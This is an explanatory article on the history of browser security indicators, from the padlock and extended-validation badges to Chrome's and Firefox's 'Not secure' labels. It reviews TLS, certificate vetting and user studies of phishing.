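# Removing reassuring security indicators, from the browser padlock to extended-validation badges

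## What a padlock and an extended-validation badge certify

A security indicator is an icon, colour or piece of text that a web browser displays in or near its address bar to summarise the security of a page. The best known is the padlock, which browsers displayed when the connection to a site was encrypted. In the late 2000s browsers added the extended-validation badge, which put the registered name of the company behind a site next to the site's address. Browser makers intended both signs to reassure. Between 2014 and 2026 the makers of Chrome and Firefox moved towards marking pages with insecure connections instead. Both browsers took the company name out of the address bar, and Chrome also dropped the padlock. Some makers of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in software, such as browsing or sending messages) now put "protected" or "safe mode" labels on their products, so the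 browser makers' experience may be useful to them. How useful depends first on what the two browser signs certified, which was less than many people supposed.

### What happens when a browser opens an HTTPS page

Browsers and web servers exchange pages using a protocol called HTTP. HTTP doesn't encrypt messages, so anyone who runs a network along the way, such as a café's Wi-Fi, can read a password or alter a page in transit. HTTPS runs HTTP inside an encrypted channel, which it sets up using another protocol, Transport Layer Security (TLS).

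The channel depends on a certificate, a small signed file that binds a domain name such as example.com to a public key. The site's operator keeps the matching private key secret. Only the holder of the private key can sign with it, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. An organisation called a certificate authority signs the certificate, and every browser comes with a list of authorities it trusts.

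Rescorla, in *RFC 9846*, the 2026 text of the TLS 1.3 standard, sets out the opening exchange between browser and server. Leaving aside optional shortcuts, it goes like this:

1. The browser sends a fresh random number, a list of the encryption methods it supports and its half of a key exchange. The server replies with its own half. From the two halves both sides compute the same secret keys, which an eavesdropper who saw both messages cannot do. Everything after this point is encrypted.
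2. The server sends its certificate. The browser checks that a trusted authority stands behind it, that it covers the domain in the address bar and that it has not expired.
3. The server signs the whole exchange so far with its private key. This step is necessary because certificates are public, and anyone can download a bank's certificate and present it. An impostor cannot produce the signature, and cannot reuse an old one either, because the exchange includes the browser's fresh random number.
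4. Each side sends a keyed checksum of the exchange, which confirms that both hold the same keys and that nobody has altered the messages. The page itself can then follow.

If the certificate fails its checks, most browsers stop and display a warning. If everything succeeds, then according to Rescorla, only the two endpoints should be able to read the data, and nobody should be able to change it without detection, even if an attacker has complete control of the network. An observer can still see roughly how much data passes. The browser has also verified that the server holds the key certified for that domain.

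Valid HTTPS provides a strong but narrow guarantee. In the 2016 study *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators*, Felt, Reeder and colleagues at Google and Berkeley distinguished the security of a connection from the trustworthiness of a website. They wrote that valid HTTPS makes the connection private and tamper-free, but the site itself "could be malicious or compromised". Encryption protects a credit card number on its way to the server, but doesn't control who runs the server or what they do with the number.

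### Domain validation and extended validation

Certificate authorities do very different amounts of checking before they issue a certificate. Domain-validated certificates require the least. Aas (2015), in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware*, wrote that they tie a key to a domain and convey nothing about the site's content or operator. Aas heads the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, which issues these certificates for free. An extended-validation (EV) certificate also ties the domain to a legal entity whose existence the authority has checked. EV certificates date from 2007. They cost more because people have to do part of the checking, as The Register explained in *Google to bury indicator for Extended Validation certs in Chrome*.

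The comparison below takes its vetting rules from *About EV SSL*, by the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on the rules for issuing certificates. The prices and descriptions of browser displays come from *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019).

| | Domain-validated | Extended-validation |
|---|---|---|
| What the authority checks | Control of the domain name | Control of the domain name, plus (for a private company) legal registration, active status on the register, a physical business presence and absence from government prohibited lists |
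| Effort | Automatic | Days or weeks |
| Cost | Free or cheap | A premium price |
| Address bar in Chrome and Firefox, early 2019 | Padlock | Padlock, legal name and country |

An intermediate grade of certificate carries a verified organisation name but requires lighter vetting than extended validation. Browsers displayed it just like a domain-validated certificate, so users had no reason to know that it existed.

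The checks also remain valid for different periods. Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, certificates issued since 15 March 2026 may last no more than 200 days, and the limit falls to 47 days in March 2029. By then, an authority issuing a certificate will be able to reuse a check of domain control for only ten days, but a check of the company's identity for 398 days. The domain check can be automated, while the identity check is more expensive.

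A company name in the address bar meant that the site had an EV certificate. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Extended Validation Guidelines* (2026), the primary purposes of such a certificate are to identify the legal entity that controls a site and to enable encryption. A secondary purpose is to help against phishing, the practice of tricking people into giving secrets to a site that imitates one they trust. Under the guidelines, an EV certificate offers no assurance that the named company is actively in business, obeys the law, deals honestly or is "safe" to do business with. While the first version of the rules was still in draft, a page on MozillaWiki, the documentation site of the project behind Firefox, already warned that EV does not mean "secure" or "safe".

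The hope of stopping phishing therefore depended on users noticing when the badge was missing. In Thompson and colleagues' reconstruction of the reasoning, a criminal imitating a bank should be unable to get an EV certificate in the bank's name, so the fake site will lack the badge, and a customer might notice and leave. This asks a lot of a customer who wants to pay a bill, because they have to remember that the real site has a badge, look for it on each visit, and treat its absence as a warning.

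Even a customer who did all this could be confused by the name. Thompson and colleagues give the example of mint.com, a personal finance site whose certificate named "Intuit Inc." The certificate was correct, since a site's brand can differ from the name of the legal entity behind it. But someone who knew the service only as Mint would have seen an unfamiliar company name beside the genuine site's address. Learning to ignore such mismatches also teaches people to ignore a wrong name on a fake site.

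### How a fraudster gets a padlock

Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) registered the domain ebay-login.net for the laboratory study reported in *You've Been Warned*, in which they sent participants imitation phishing emails. To recognize from the name that the domain isn't eBay's, a reader has to know that eBay's own pages are under ebay.com and that ebay-login.net is a separate domain. A fraudster could register a similar name today and put a copy of eBay's login page on it.

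The fraudster now needs a certificate. Let's Encrypt's *How It Works* describes a procedure that involves no person at the authority. A program on the fraudster's server requests a certificate for ebay-login.net, and the authority responds with a challenge, such as placing a particular file at a particular address on the site. Once the program has placed the file, the authority checks for it from several points on the internet, which makes it harder to fake the result by interfering with one network route. The check succeeds because the fraudster controls ebay-login.net. The program then submits its public key in a signed request, and the authority issues the certificate.

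A victim follows a link in an email to a phishing site. Her browser finds that the site's certificate comes from a trusted authority, is in date and covers the exact domain in the address bar, and the server proves that it holds the matching key. A browser that uses a padlock therefore displays one. Encryption prevents anyone else on the network from reading her password, but the thief who runs the site receives it. The padlock is accurate because the connection is encrypted and goes to the domain shown, and the fraud breaks no rule of the certificate system.

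However, the CA/Browser Forum's rules long required certificate authorities to have procedures for giving "high risk" requests extra verification, and an authority might have put a suspicious-looking name, such as one containing "ebay", in that class. Such a name could still get a certificate if it passed the extra checks. The forum's *About the Baseline Requirements* lists a release of 2 December 2026 that removes the "High Risk" language from both the baseline and the EV rules.

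Critics of Let's Encrypt worried that free certificates would make phishing pages look more legitimate. Aas replied that a certificate authority is badly placed to judge which sites to refuse, because it has little continuing view of a site's content, which can change much faster than anyone issues or revokes certificates. Refusing a certificate also does little for the user, who merely sees no padlock, whereas a browser with its own phishing filter can show a warning. And a fraudster whom one authority turns away can go to another, so the protection is only as good as the least careful authority on the browser's list. This last argument seems the hardest to answer, at least while browsers display the same padlock for all authorities. For some years, Let's Encrypt checked applicants against Google's Safe Browsing list of known malicious sites, but it stopped on 10 January 2019. The check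 would probably have missed a newly launched site.

The worry about appearances still had a basis. In *Let's Encrypt are enabling the bad guys, and why they should*, the security researcher Helme acknowledged that domains imitating PayPal held valid Let's Encrypt certificates. He attributed much of the problem to security indicators that carry too many meanings, which is a fault in the display rather than in the issuing of certificates.

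An EV certificate is harder for a fraudster to get because it requires a registered company and a wait, though researchers later obtained some with misleading names.

### Kinds of indicator

A positive indicator, such as the padlock or the company name, appears when something is in a good state. A negative indicator, such as the words "Not secure" beside an address, appears when something is in a bad state. The choice between them determines what users see in the ordinary case, because a positive indicator signals danger only by being absent, and a negative indicator signals safety the same way.

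Indicators can also be passive or active. Passive indicators, such as the padlock, the EV badge and the "Not secure" label, sit on the screen, where the user can ignore them. Active indicators interrupt the task and require a choice, such as whether to leave a suspected phishing site or continue past a full-page warning. Positive indicators are rarely active, presumably because few people want to be interrupted to learn that nothing is wrong.

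Interruption appears to matter a great deal. When Egelman and colleagues showed active phishing warnings to participants who had fallen for the imitation emails, 79% heeded them. Only one of the ten people in the passive group heeded the passive warning. These numbers are small, and the passive warning also differed in that it offered no choices or recommendations.

### Three ways an indicator can fail

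Users may not notice whether an EV badge is present. Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst, in *Why Phishing Works*, examined about 200 recorded phishing attacks and attributed the success of some to what they called bounded attention, meaning that people busy with a task do not look at security signs because security is seldom their goal. An absent sign is even harder to notice. The version of Firefox they studied displayed four signs on encrypted pages and none of them on other pages, so a user in danger had to notice four missing signs. The EV badge also depended on users noticing its absence.

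Users who notice the padlock may still misunderstand it. Someone who takes it to mean that a shop is honest is falsely reassured, because the certificate does not certify honesty. Browsers sometimes made this mistake easy to make. Felt and colleagues pointed out that a user who clicked through a warning to reach a malicious site could then see a neutral or positive indicator in the address bar, because nothing was wrong with the connection. Of the major browsers they examined, Microsoft's Edge avoided this by changing its indicator to match the warning.

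An attacker may also obtain a padlock. The fraudster at ebay-login.net qualified for a real one. An easier method is to put a picture of a padlock inside the page, which the site controls, rather than in the area around it, which the browser controls. Dhamija and colleagues found that users who know to look for a padlock may accept such a picture. Some legitimate companies had put padlock pictures on their own login pages, which must have encouraged this mistake.

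These failures need different fixes, and fixing one can make another worse. Making an indicator larger may help if people overlook it, but if they misread it, more people will do so. Stricter issuing rules make an indicator harder for attackers to obtain but don't help users who never look at it.

The failures also depend on each other. Egelman and colleagues analysed their warnings with a model from research on warning labels, in which a sign can change behaviour only if a person notices it, understands it, believes it and is motivated to act. A badge that nobody notices can't protect anyone, but it can't falsely reassure anyone either. A padlock on a fraudulent site does harm when the victim notices it and thinks it means the site's owner is honest. So if users in an experiment behave the same with and without a company name in the address bar, that is evidence that the name is useless,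 but not that it is misleading. To show that the padlock misleads, researchers have to ask people what they think it means.

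## 1994–2009: browsers add the badges and laboratory tests find them weak

Netscape, which designed SSL, the forerunner of TLS, released its Navigator browser in 1994. Navigator displayed a small key in the corner of its window, broken on ordinary pages and whole on encrypted ones. Later versions replaced the key with an open or closed padlock. Few pages used encryption then, mostly those that asked for a credit card number, and shoppers had reason to hesitate before sending one over an open network, so it made sense to mark the rare encrypted page. The broken key was in effect a warning on nearly every page. Nobody could heed it and still use the web, and browsers later stopped marking unencrypted pages.

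By the mid-2000s fraudsters had little trouble getting a padlock. *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks* (Jackson, Simon and colleagues, 2007) cites phishing sites that used encryption, such as one at visa-secure.com in 2004. *Browser Interfaces and Extended Validation SSL Certificates* (Biddle, van Oorschot and colleagues, 2009) attributes the creation of extended-validation (EV) certificates partly to lax issuing. Some authorities sold ordinary certificates for as little as $30 without properly checking the information in them, and some offered free 30-day trials, which suited short-lived phishing sites. Certificate authorities and browser makers responded through the CA/Browser Forum with EV certificates, which required a registered company, and a browser display to go with them. Microsoft's Internet Explorer 7, the first browser with such a display,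 turned the address bar green and put the site owner's name beside the padlock.

Preventing fraud may not have been the only motive for EV certificates. Biddle and colleagues mentioned, with some worry, a view that the certificates were meant to increase the share of shoppers who complete a purchase, whether or not buying was in their interest. A badge can increase purchases without helping anyone spot a fake site.

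### What people thought "secure" meant

The padlock had been in use for years before researchers published much about how people understood it. *Users' conceptions of web security* (Friedman, Hurley and colleagues, 2002) reported two-hour interviews with 72 people, 24 each from a rural community in Maine, a professional suburb in New Jersey and a high-technology community in California. The interviewees defined a secure connection, drew one, and then judged whether the connection shown in each of four browser screenshots was secure. Many people in all three places, including the high-technology community, judged wrongly.

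The icon itself may be part of the problem. *It builds trust with the customers*, by von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, quotes Friedman and colleagues, who wrote that a key or padlock suggests a "place" that someone can make secure, while encryption protects information in transit. Someone who thinks of a website as a locked building may well assume that whatever is inside is safe.

Dhamija and colleagues asked 22 university students and staff what the padlock meant. Ten said it had to do with securing data sent from the user to the site, which is correct but incomplete. Five associated it with security but could not say what was secure, and four had no idea. One thought it meant the site could not read passwords or set cookies. These answers are evidence of ignorance and vagueness more than of confident false belief. Fifteen of the 22 also said they never paid attention to the padlock.

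Participants' main task in that study was to tell real sites from fake ones. They saw 19 sites in random order, 12 of them fake, and knew that some would be. They averaged 11.6 correct answers. The best fake, a copy of Bank of the West's home page at bankofthevvest.com (with two v's instead of a w), fooled 20 of the 22 participants. Several found its animated bear convincing. Six clicked its logo of the certificate authority VeriSign, which opened a genuine VeriSign page confirming the real bank's certificate, though any site can link to such a page. A genuine, encrypted page from the broker E*Trade, which had a plain design for mobile phones, was rejected by 77% of participants.

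Five participants judged sites only by the content of the page and never looked at the browser's signs. They had the five lowest scores, between 6 and 9 out of 19, which is worse than the average expected from tossing a coin. Dhamija and colleagues concluded that showing a sign when a site can be trusted is not enough and that alerting users when it can't is at least as important, but browser makers took about a decade to act on this.

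### Logging in without the padlock

People who know they are looking for fakes behave differently from people paying a bill, so this study could not measure whether anyone notices a padlock in ordinary use. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) came closer in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*. They recruited 67 customers of a single bank around Harvard, most of them students, and asked them to do tasks on the bank's website, such as finding the date of the last statement. Twenty-eight used their own accounts. The rest played a doctor with a test account, and about half of these read an extra paragraph saying that the doctor wanted to protect his password.

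A program on the laptop altered the pages participants saw. On one login it removed both signs of HTTPS, the "https" in the address and the lock at the bottom of the window, as an attacker on the network could. All 63 participants whose actions the researchers could verify entered their passwords, including 27 customers using their own accounts. Nobody mentioned the missing signs when asked about difficulties with the task. Ignorance of the signs cannot fully explain this, because three participants brought up HTTPS signs afterwards when explaining a different clue.

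On the next login the program also replaced the customer's "site-authentication image" with a notice about maintenance. The customer had chosen this picture earlier, and the bank displayed it above the password box to prove that the site was genuine. Of 60 participants, 58 logged in anyway, including 23 of the 25 using their own accounts, although the bank had repeatedly told customers not to log in without the image. A large number of participants, 27 of 57, stopped only when a full-page warning appeared.

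One participant who continued past that warning wrote that he had ignored it "on seeing the proper" image and had then entered his password. Banks had encouraged this reasoning. ING Direct, for example, told customers that when the image appeared they would know "immediately that it's safe to enter your Login PIN", although an attacker could fetch the image from the real bank and show it to them. For this one participant, a reassuring sign cancelled a warning, which is worse than having no effect. The images also complicate the main result. Schechter and colleagues cautioned that customers whose bank tells them to check a picture may pay less attention to the padlock than other people do.

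An earlier experiment seems to contradict all this, because it found that people commonly looked at the lock. *Gathering evidence* (Whalen and Inkpen, 2005) used an eye tracker to record where people looked while they browsed. Hardly anyone clicked on the lock for more information, though, and people stopped looking for security information once they had signed in.

The instructions probably account for much of the difference. In the second half of their experiment, Whalen and Inkpen told participants to behave securely. Before that, according to Schechter and colleagues, many didn't check whether a page was secure, because the login and card details belonged to the experiment and not to them. *Real world decision making logging into secure vs insecure websites* (2017) goes further, reporting no security-directed behaviour at all in the same experiment until the prompt. Eye tracking recorded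 some searching for the lock in the wrong part of the screen, but on either account people could find it when someone gave them a reason to look, which a fraudster's email doesn't do.

### Internet Explorer 7's green bar

The EV signs were bigger and brighter than the padlock, but users had never seen them before. Jackson and colleagues tested the signs in September 2006 on 27 people from the Seattle area, with an average age of 47. EV certificates were not yet in use, so the researchers forged them for copies of PayPal and Bank of the West. Participants first logged in to both sites to learn what they normally looked like. They then judged whether each of 12 sites was genuine or fake.

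One group saw the green bar on the genuine sites without any explanation, another saw it after reading the part of Internet Explorer's help file that described it, and a control group never saw it. The fake sites mainly used either an address that differed from the real one by a few pixels or a picture-in-picture attack. This attack drew a working imitation of a browser window inside the page, with its own address bar, lock and false report from the browser's phishing filter.

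People who saw the green bar without explanation did no better than the control group, and none of them mentioned the colour when asked which features they had used. The imitation windows fooled participants 63% of the time and the near-identical addresses 48% of the time when no warning appeared. Because participants knew they were looking for fakes, Jackson and colleagues regarded the results as an upper limit on how well the display would work in practice.

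### When no warning appears

Reading the help file made people more likely to accept sites as genuine, whether real or fake. The trained group did better on a real PayPal page that confused many others because it asked for a password without a username. But they also accepted the imitation windows more often than the control group did.

The statistical evidence for the second effect is thin, and taken alone, the result could be due to chance. The difference from the control group was statistically significant (p = .042), but the difference from the untrained group just missed the usual threshold (p = .051), and the groups averaged nine people each. There was no significant difference for the near-identical addresses.

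The participants' comments make it more credible. The help file described the phishing filter as well as the green bar, and several people in the trained group focused on the filter and expected it to warn them about every phishing page. When a fake page produced no warning, they assumed it was genuine and disregarded the missing green bar, the clue the training was meant to teach them.

This mistake is understandable, because a missing warning is evidence of safety. Suppose that half of 100 pages are fake, and a filter flags 80% of the fakes and none of the genuine pages. Then 50 genuine pages and 10 fakes appear without a warning, so an unflagged page has a one-in-six chance of being fake, down from one in two. Someone who believes the filter catches everything thinks the chance is zero and sees no point in checking the address. As people trust the filter more, they check less, so each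 fake it misses can do more harm.

Negative indicators can also cause false reassurance. How much they cause depends partly on how many bad cases they catch. A phishing filter of that period relied on a list that somebody had to keep up to date, so it inevitably missed new sites. A browser can always detect whether a connection is encrypted, so it can mark every unencrypted page. But a user who sees no mark may still conclude that the site is honest, when the lack of a mark means only that the connection is encrypted.

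Jackson and colleagues found that warnings worked when they appeared. People fell for near-identical addresses 11% of the time when the browser displayed a "suspicious page" warning, and 48% of the time without one. They advised writing browser documentation that does not suggest the filter behind these warnings is perfect.

### Attempts at a better display

In response to the Internet Explorer result, Phillip Hallam-Baker of VeriSign, a certificate authority, wrote on a web standards mailing list that he would class the paper as an attack on Internet Explorer 7's EV display "and not on the EV certificate concept". Staikos (2007), a developer of the KDE browser, quoted this in a reply and doubted that anything less than a customisable interface could defeat imitation windows. Hallam-Baker had a point, since one bad display doesn't prove that every display would fail. But identity checks protect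 users only if some display makes the result clear to them, and researchers at Carleton University in Ottawa went on to try other displays.

In *Exploring User Reactions to New Browser Cues for Extended Validation Certificates*, Sobey, Biddle and colleagues (2008) tracked the gaze of 28 people, mostly undergraduates, as they looked up prices in seven mock online shops. An early test version of Firefox 3 had a small clickable area to the left of the address that opened a box with details of the site's identity. No participant noticed it. The researchers also built a replacement, a larger white button with one, two or three green lights depending on the certificate. Fifteen people noticed the button, and 22 said they would prefer it at home.

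The eye tracker supported these reports. Those who said they had noticed the button looked at it for an average of 1.1 seconds at a time, while the others looked for about a quarter of a second at most. Three people used the lights to decide whether to trust a shop, but nobody clicked the button, and some said they did not know what it meant. The test version's complete failure is weak evidence about Firefox's eventual EV badge, because that badge put the company's name in the address bar.

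After each shop, participants rated from 1 to 10 how willing they would be to use their own credit card there. The 11 who had looked at some security sign, old or new, during every task gave average ratings of 3.41 to unencrypted shops, 5.50 to shops with an ordinary certificate and 5.95 to shops with an EV certificate. The difference between the first two ratings was statistically significant, but the difference between the last two was not. The other 17 participants' ratings did not differ significantly between the three kinds of shop. Encryption signs therefore affected people who looked at them, but the additional identity check made little difference even to this group. It is sensible to want encryption before sending a card number, so these results do not show that the padlock misled anyone.

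Biddle and colleagues redesigned the information box that opens when a user clicks the lock. They showed 40 people, 22 of them full-time students, pictures of Internet Explorer 7's boxes and of their own versions for an imaginary bank. Their versions avoided the words "encrypted", "certificate" and "secure", and separated how confident the user could be of the site's identity from whether anyone could eavesdrop on the data. Participants then judged whether data sent to the site was safe from interception. With the EV versions, 38 of 40 correctly answered yes for the new design and 29 for Internet Explorer's. With ordinary certificates, 34 and 26 did, but the difference was not significant.

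The biggest improvement, from 2 correct answers to 26, was for self-signed certificates, which a site's operator signs without any outside authority, but it is also the most debatable. The researchers counted "yes" as correct because such a connection is encrypted. However, an attacker who controls the network can substitute another self-signed certificate and read everything, so "no" was also a reasonable answer. Participants were also slightly more willing to enter their bank details on a self-signed site when they saw the new box, though willingness was very low with both designs. Explaining encryption more clearly may have created a little unwarranted trust.

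Better wording helped people who read it. But participants in this study had the box in front of them and an experimenter asking about it, whereas nobody in the Carleton group's previous experiment had clicked.

### Students, borrowed accounts and old browsers

Schechter and colleagues measured the effect of role play, an obvious weakness of this research. Participants using their own accounts gave up at an earlier clue, on average, than those playing the doctor (p = .037). Studies with invented accounts may therefore make people look more careless than they are. But participants using their own accounts also ignored the missing padlock, so that result does not depend on role play. They may have felt safe in a university building, though. Three people also refused to sign the consent form because of concerns about their banking data, so the study may have missed the most careful customers.

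Telling participants to look for fakes has the opposite effect. It gave the padlock and the green bar a better chance of working than they would have had in daily use, so their poor performance in those tests is harder to dismiss.

The small samples weaken some results more than others. When none of 27 people reacts to a missing padlock, the true share who would react could be as high as about one in ten but is very unlikely to be half. The comparison of EV groups averaging nine people is much weaker evidence and could easily have missed a modest benefit. Jackson and colleagues also thought the EV display might become more useful as people got to know it, as did Sobey and colleagues. A laboratory test of a brand-new sign could not settle that, and it remained a fair defence of the badge until Thompson and colleagues ran a far larger field experiment in 2019.

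Later results don't suggest that a decade of new indicators had made people much better at recognizing a fake. The browsers in the earlier studies are long out of use, and Internet Explorer 6, which the bank customers used, put its lock at the bottom right of the window, far from the address. In *Why phishing still works*, Alsharnouby, Alaca and Chiasson (2015) tested whether newer designs did better, using an eye tracker and participants who knew to look for fakes. The participants detected 53% of the phishing sites. The average detection rate for the 12 fakes that Dhamija and colleagues had used nine years earlier also works out at 53%, although the exact match is a coincidence because the two studies used different sites.

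## 2014–2018: Chrome and Firefox begin marking insecure pages instead

In 2014 browsers did not warn users about unencrypted pages, the least secure kind, and showed either a neutral icon or none at all. They gave pages that arrived over HTTPS a padlock, and usually showed a full-screen warning if a page's certificate failed its checks. Customers of a shop with an expired certificate therefore saw an alarming warning, while a shop that had never had a certificate looked ordinary, even though anyone on the network could read and alter its pages.

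In *Proposal*, posted to four mailing lists on 12 December 2014, Palmer (2014) of Chrome's security team called on all browsers to gradually mark HTTP pages as non-secure. The team argued that spying and tampering on the network were already common, and linked to reports that the NSA used Google's cookies to pick hacking targets and that Comcast's Wi-Fi inserted advertisements into other people's pages. The team also cited the bank experiment by Schechter and colleagues, in which nobody reacted to the missing padlock. Yet HTTP pages, which the team said had "no chance of security", were the only pages on which browsers were guaranteed to show no warning.

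Chromium's proposal page, *Marking HTTP As Non-Secure*, also contains a tentative schedule tied to the share of browsing that used HTTPS. Above 65%, browsers would mark HTTP pages as "dubious", like encrypted pages with minor faults. Above 75%, they would mark them as non-secure, like pages with broken encryption. Above 85%, they would stop marking secure pages. The team was therefore considering removing the padlock from the beginning, because it expected encryption to become normal. The proposal did not argue that people misread the padlock.

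### Objections on the mailing lists

Web developers replied within the hour. Eduardo Robles Elvira liked the idea but pointed out that certificates had traditionally cost money, which had kept small sites from using them. Palmer agreed and hoped that Let's Encrypt, which had not yet opened, would help.

Igor Bukanov raised a harder problem, which was that moving an old page to HTTPS could make it worse for visitors. If the page contained a video that loaded over HTTP, browsers would block the video, because an attacker could use an unencrypted component to take over the encrypted page around it. Palmer called this a collective action problem, since each site had to wait for the sites it loaded content from, and suggested that owners ask those sites to offer HTTPS.

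Another developer asked why a static page about a company needed a certificate. Domenic Denicola answered that someone on the network could insert bad things about the company into the page without visitors knowing. Palmer added that a browser can't tell a page about health or politics from one about cute cats, so it should describe the connection and let people decide how much it matters.

Christian Heutger objected that domain-validated certificates prove nothing about who runs a site, so people could still be phished over an encrypted connection. He proposed a red padlock for HTTP, a yellow one for ordinary HTTPS and a green one for extended validation, and warned that calling HTTPS "secure" would cause more confusion. Palmer replied that with HTTPS a user has to trust only the site's operator, rather than every network operator in between as well. That is a good argument for encryption,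 but it doesn't address Heutger's worry about the word "secure", which Chrome put next to its padlock in 2016.

### What people thought Chrome's icons meant

Chrome's team first studied how well people understood the existing icons. Felt and colleagues had met many tech-savvy people in India who did not associate the icons with security, and then found that one researcher's American sibling was just as confused. In 2015 they offered volunteers a Chrome extension that waited until the user visited an HTTP or HTTPS site, then asked what the icon beside the address meant. People answered in their own words. Of the 1,329 who answered, 733 were asked about the green padlock and 596 about the white page symbol that Chrome displayed for HTTP.

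Almost everyone connected the padlock with security. Felt and colleagues coded 40.1% of the answers as describing the connection, 34.4% as naming a protocol such as HTTPS and 35.7% as mentioning security in general, with some overlap. Only about 3% said that HTTPS vouched for the site's trustworthiness. That figure may well understate how many people misunderstood the padlock, because answers like "Security, safe, protection" could refer to the connection or to the site itself.

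The HTTP icon did much worse. Only 21.2% of answers said that it meant something was not secure. Another 17.4% mentioned a protocol, mostly to say that the page used HTTP or did not use HTTPS. Some of these people probably understood the risk, but even counting all of them, the total would be at most 39%. The largest group, 23.8%, described the menu that the icon opened, perhaps because they had clicked it to find out what to write. Others took the icon for a missing site logo (6.8%) or said that it marked a regular web page (8.4%), which was reasonable when so many pages used HTTP.

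The sample was far from typical. Of those who answered, 90.4% were men and about 71% were under 35, and many had heard of the extension through technology sites such as TechCrunch. Felt and colleagues argued that Chrome users in general probably understood even less. This bias strengthens the finding that people did not understand the HTTP icon but weakens the good result for the padlock, because people who read technology news are more likely than others to know what HTTPS is.

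### Choosing the words "Secure" and "Not secure"

Felt and colleagues then tested forty replacement icons, made from eight shapes in five colours. They showed 1,000 Americans pairs of icons and asked which better represented a secure connection, or an insecure one. People easily separated the reassuring shapes from the alarming ones, but no single icon stood out. The lock and the shield did about equally well, and the researchers kept the lock because people had already learned from browsers to look for it. For broken HTTPS they chose a red triangle. For HTTP they chose a black circle and modified it to resemble the international symbol for information, hoping curious users would click it.

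They also tested seven wordings with each icon, on about 300 people per combination. For the green lock, "https" and "Secure" scored best, and they chose "Secure" because it was less technical. With that word, 69% of people said they would feel at least somewhat safe on the site, compared with 60% for "Private".

The scoring had a weakness. One question asked what someone might do to the user, and the options included stealing what they read and type or putting malware on their computer. The researchers treated "none of the above" as the best answer for the green lock, although an encrypted site can still install malware. When people saw "Secure", 65% chose that answer. A label could therefore score well by reassuring people about dangers that HTTPS does nothing to prevent. Felt and colleagues noticed part of this problem, writing that people seemed to see the icons as signs of security in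 general rather than of connection security specifically.

The results for HTTP pages had a similar problem, as the answers for three of the wordings beside the black circle show:

| Words beside the black circle | Someone might install malware | Someone might steal what you read and type | "I'd leave the site" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "http" | 30% | 24% | 38% |
| "Not private" | 41% | 48% | 53% |
| "Not secure" | 51% | 37% | 58% |

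People who saw "Not secure" thought of malware more often than of eavesdropping, although eavesdropping is the more direct risk of an unencrypted page. "Not private" gave a more accurate idea of the danger. The researchers chose "Not secure" because it did reasonably well and matched "Secure". The last column shows only what people said they would do, and Felt and colleagues did not expect this to match real behaviour.

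### Why the change had to wait

Suppose a browser marks every HTTP page as insecure. If 40% of page loads are encrypted, the mark appears on the other 60%. People would soon notice that nothing bad seems to happen on those pages, and they could hardly avoid so much of the web anyway. If 98% are encrypted, the mark appears on only 2% of page loads, and is unusual enough to attract attention. Once more than half of page loads are encrypted, the mark is rarer than a padlock shown on every encrypted page.

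This argument is about how quickly people get used to a warning. "Not secure" is equally true of an HTTP page whether such pages are common or rare, and the spread of HTTPS doesn't necessarily make a marked page more likely to be under attack. But most HTTP pages presumably arrive unaltered, so users see no harm after most warnings. When fewer pages carry the warning, people have fewer chances to learn to ignore it.

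Emily Schechter, the product manager for Chrome security (not the Schechter who led the bank experiment), used this reasoning when announcing the first warnings. In *Moving Towards a More Secure Web*, Schechter (2016) wrote that users do not see a missing "secure" icon as a warning, but also stop noticing warnings that appear too often. HTTPS had just passed half of Chrome's desktop page loads.

HTTPS use varied widely between countries, which a single worldwide figure hid. Felt, Barnes and colleagues reported in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* that in February 2017, 63% of page loads in Chrome on Windows used HTTPS in the United States, 36% in Japan and 29% in South Korea. If Chrome had marked every HTTP page that month, these users would have seen the mark on 37% of page loads in the United States and 71% in South Korea.

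The figures also depend on what counts as a page load. In an example from the same paper, someone searches on Google, which uses HTTPS, and reads nine results that don't. If she opens each result in a new tab, 10% of her page loads are encrypted. If she uses the back button, each return to Google counts as another encrypted load, and the figure is about 50%. For a permanent indicator, Felt, Barnes and colleagues recommended measuring time spent on pages instead, which avoids this distortion.

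### The rollout, version by version

Both browsers first marked the pages where an eavesdropper could do the most damage. This let them warn users before HTTPS was common, without marking most of the web.

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 51 | January 2017 | Crossed-out lock on HTTP pages that collect passwords |
| Chrome 56 | January 2017 | "Not secure" on HTTP pages with password or credit card fields |
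| Chrome 62 | October 2017 | "Not secure" also when a user types anything into an HTTP page, and on every HTTP page in Incognito mode |
| Chrome 68 | July 2018 | "Not secure" on all HTTP pages |
| Chrome 69 | September 2018 | The word "Secure" disappears from HTTPS pages |
| Chrome 70 | October 2018 | "Not secure" turns red when a user types into an HTTP page |
| Firefox 70 | October 2019 | Crossed-out lock on all HTTP pages; the ordinary lock turns from green to grey |

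Mozilla's *Communicating the Dangers of Non-Secure HTTP* (2017) also announced that clicking into a username or password field on an HTTP page would bring up the message "Logins entered here could be compromised". This seems a sensible place for a warning, because a person about to type a password is probably looking at the field.

Chrome's second step, in version 62, covered other kinds of data. In *Next Steps Toward More Connection Security*, Schechter (2017) argued that nobody on the network should be able to read anything a user types into a site, and that people using Incognito mode probably expect more privacy than HTTP can give.

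By February 2018 the HTTPS share was high enough for the general warning. Google's *A secure web is here to stay* (2018) reported that HTTPS accounted for over 68% of Chrome traffic on Android and Windows, and over 78% on Mac and ChromeOS. Chrome 68 followed on 24 July, and according to DigiCert's *Keeping Track of Changes in Chrome for HTTPS & HTTP Indicators* (2018) it was the first version of any major browser to warn about all HTTP pages. According to Chromium's timeline, phone screens had no room for the words, so the mobile version displayed only a circled "i". Many people therefore saw only this symbol, which does not suggest danger.

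With the general warning in place, Chrome began to tone down its signs of safety. Schechter (2018) wrote in *Evolving Chrome's security indicators* that users should expect the web to be safe by default and be warned only when there is a problem. Chrome 69 kept the padlock but removed the word "Secure", which Chrome had added about two years earlier. Schechter explained that HTTP had previously been too common for a strong red warning on every HTTP page. Chrome 70 showed red only when the user entered data on an HTTP page, and the team set no date for showing it on all of them.

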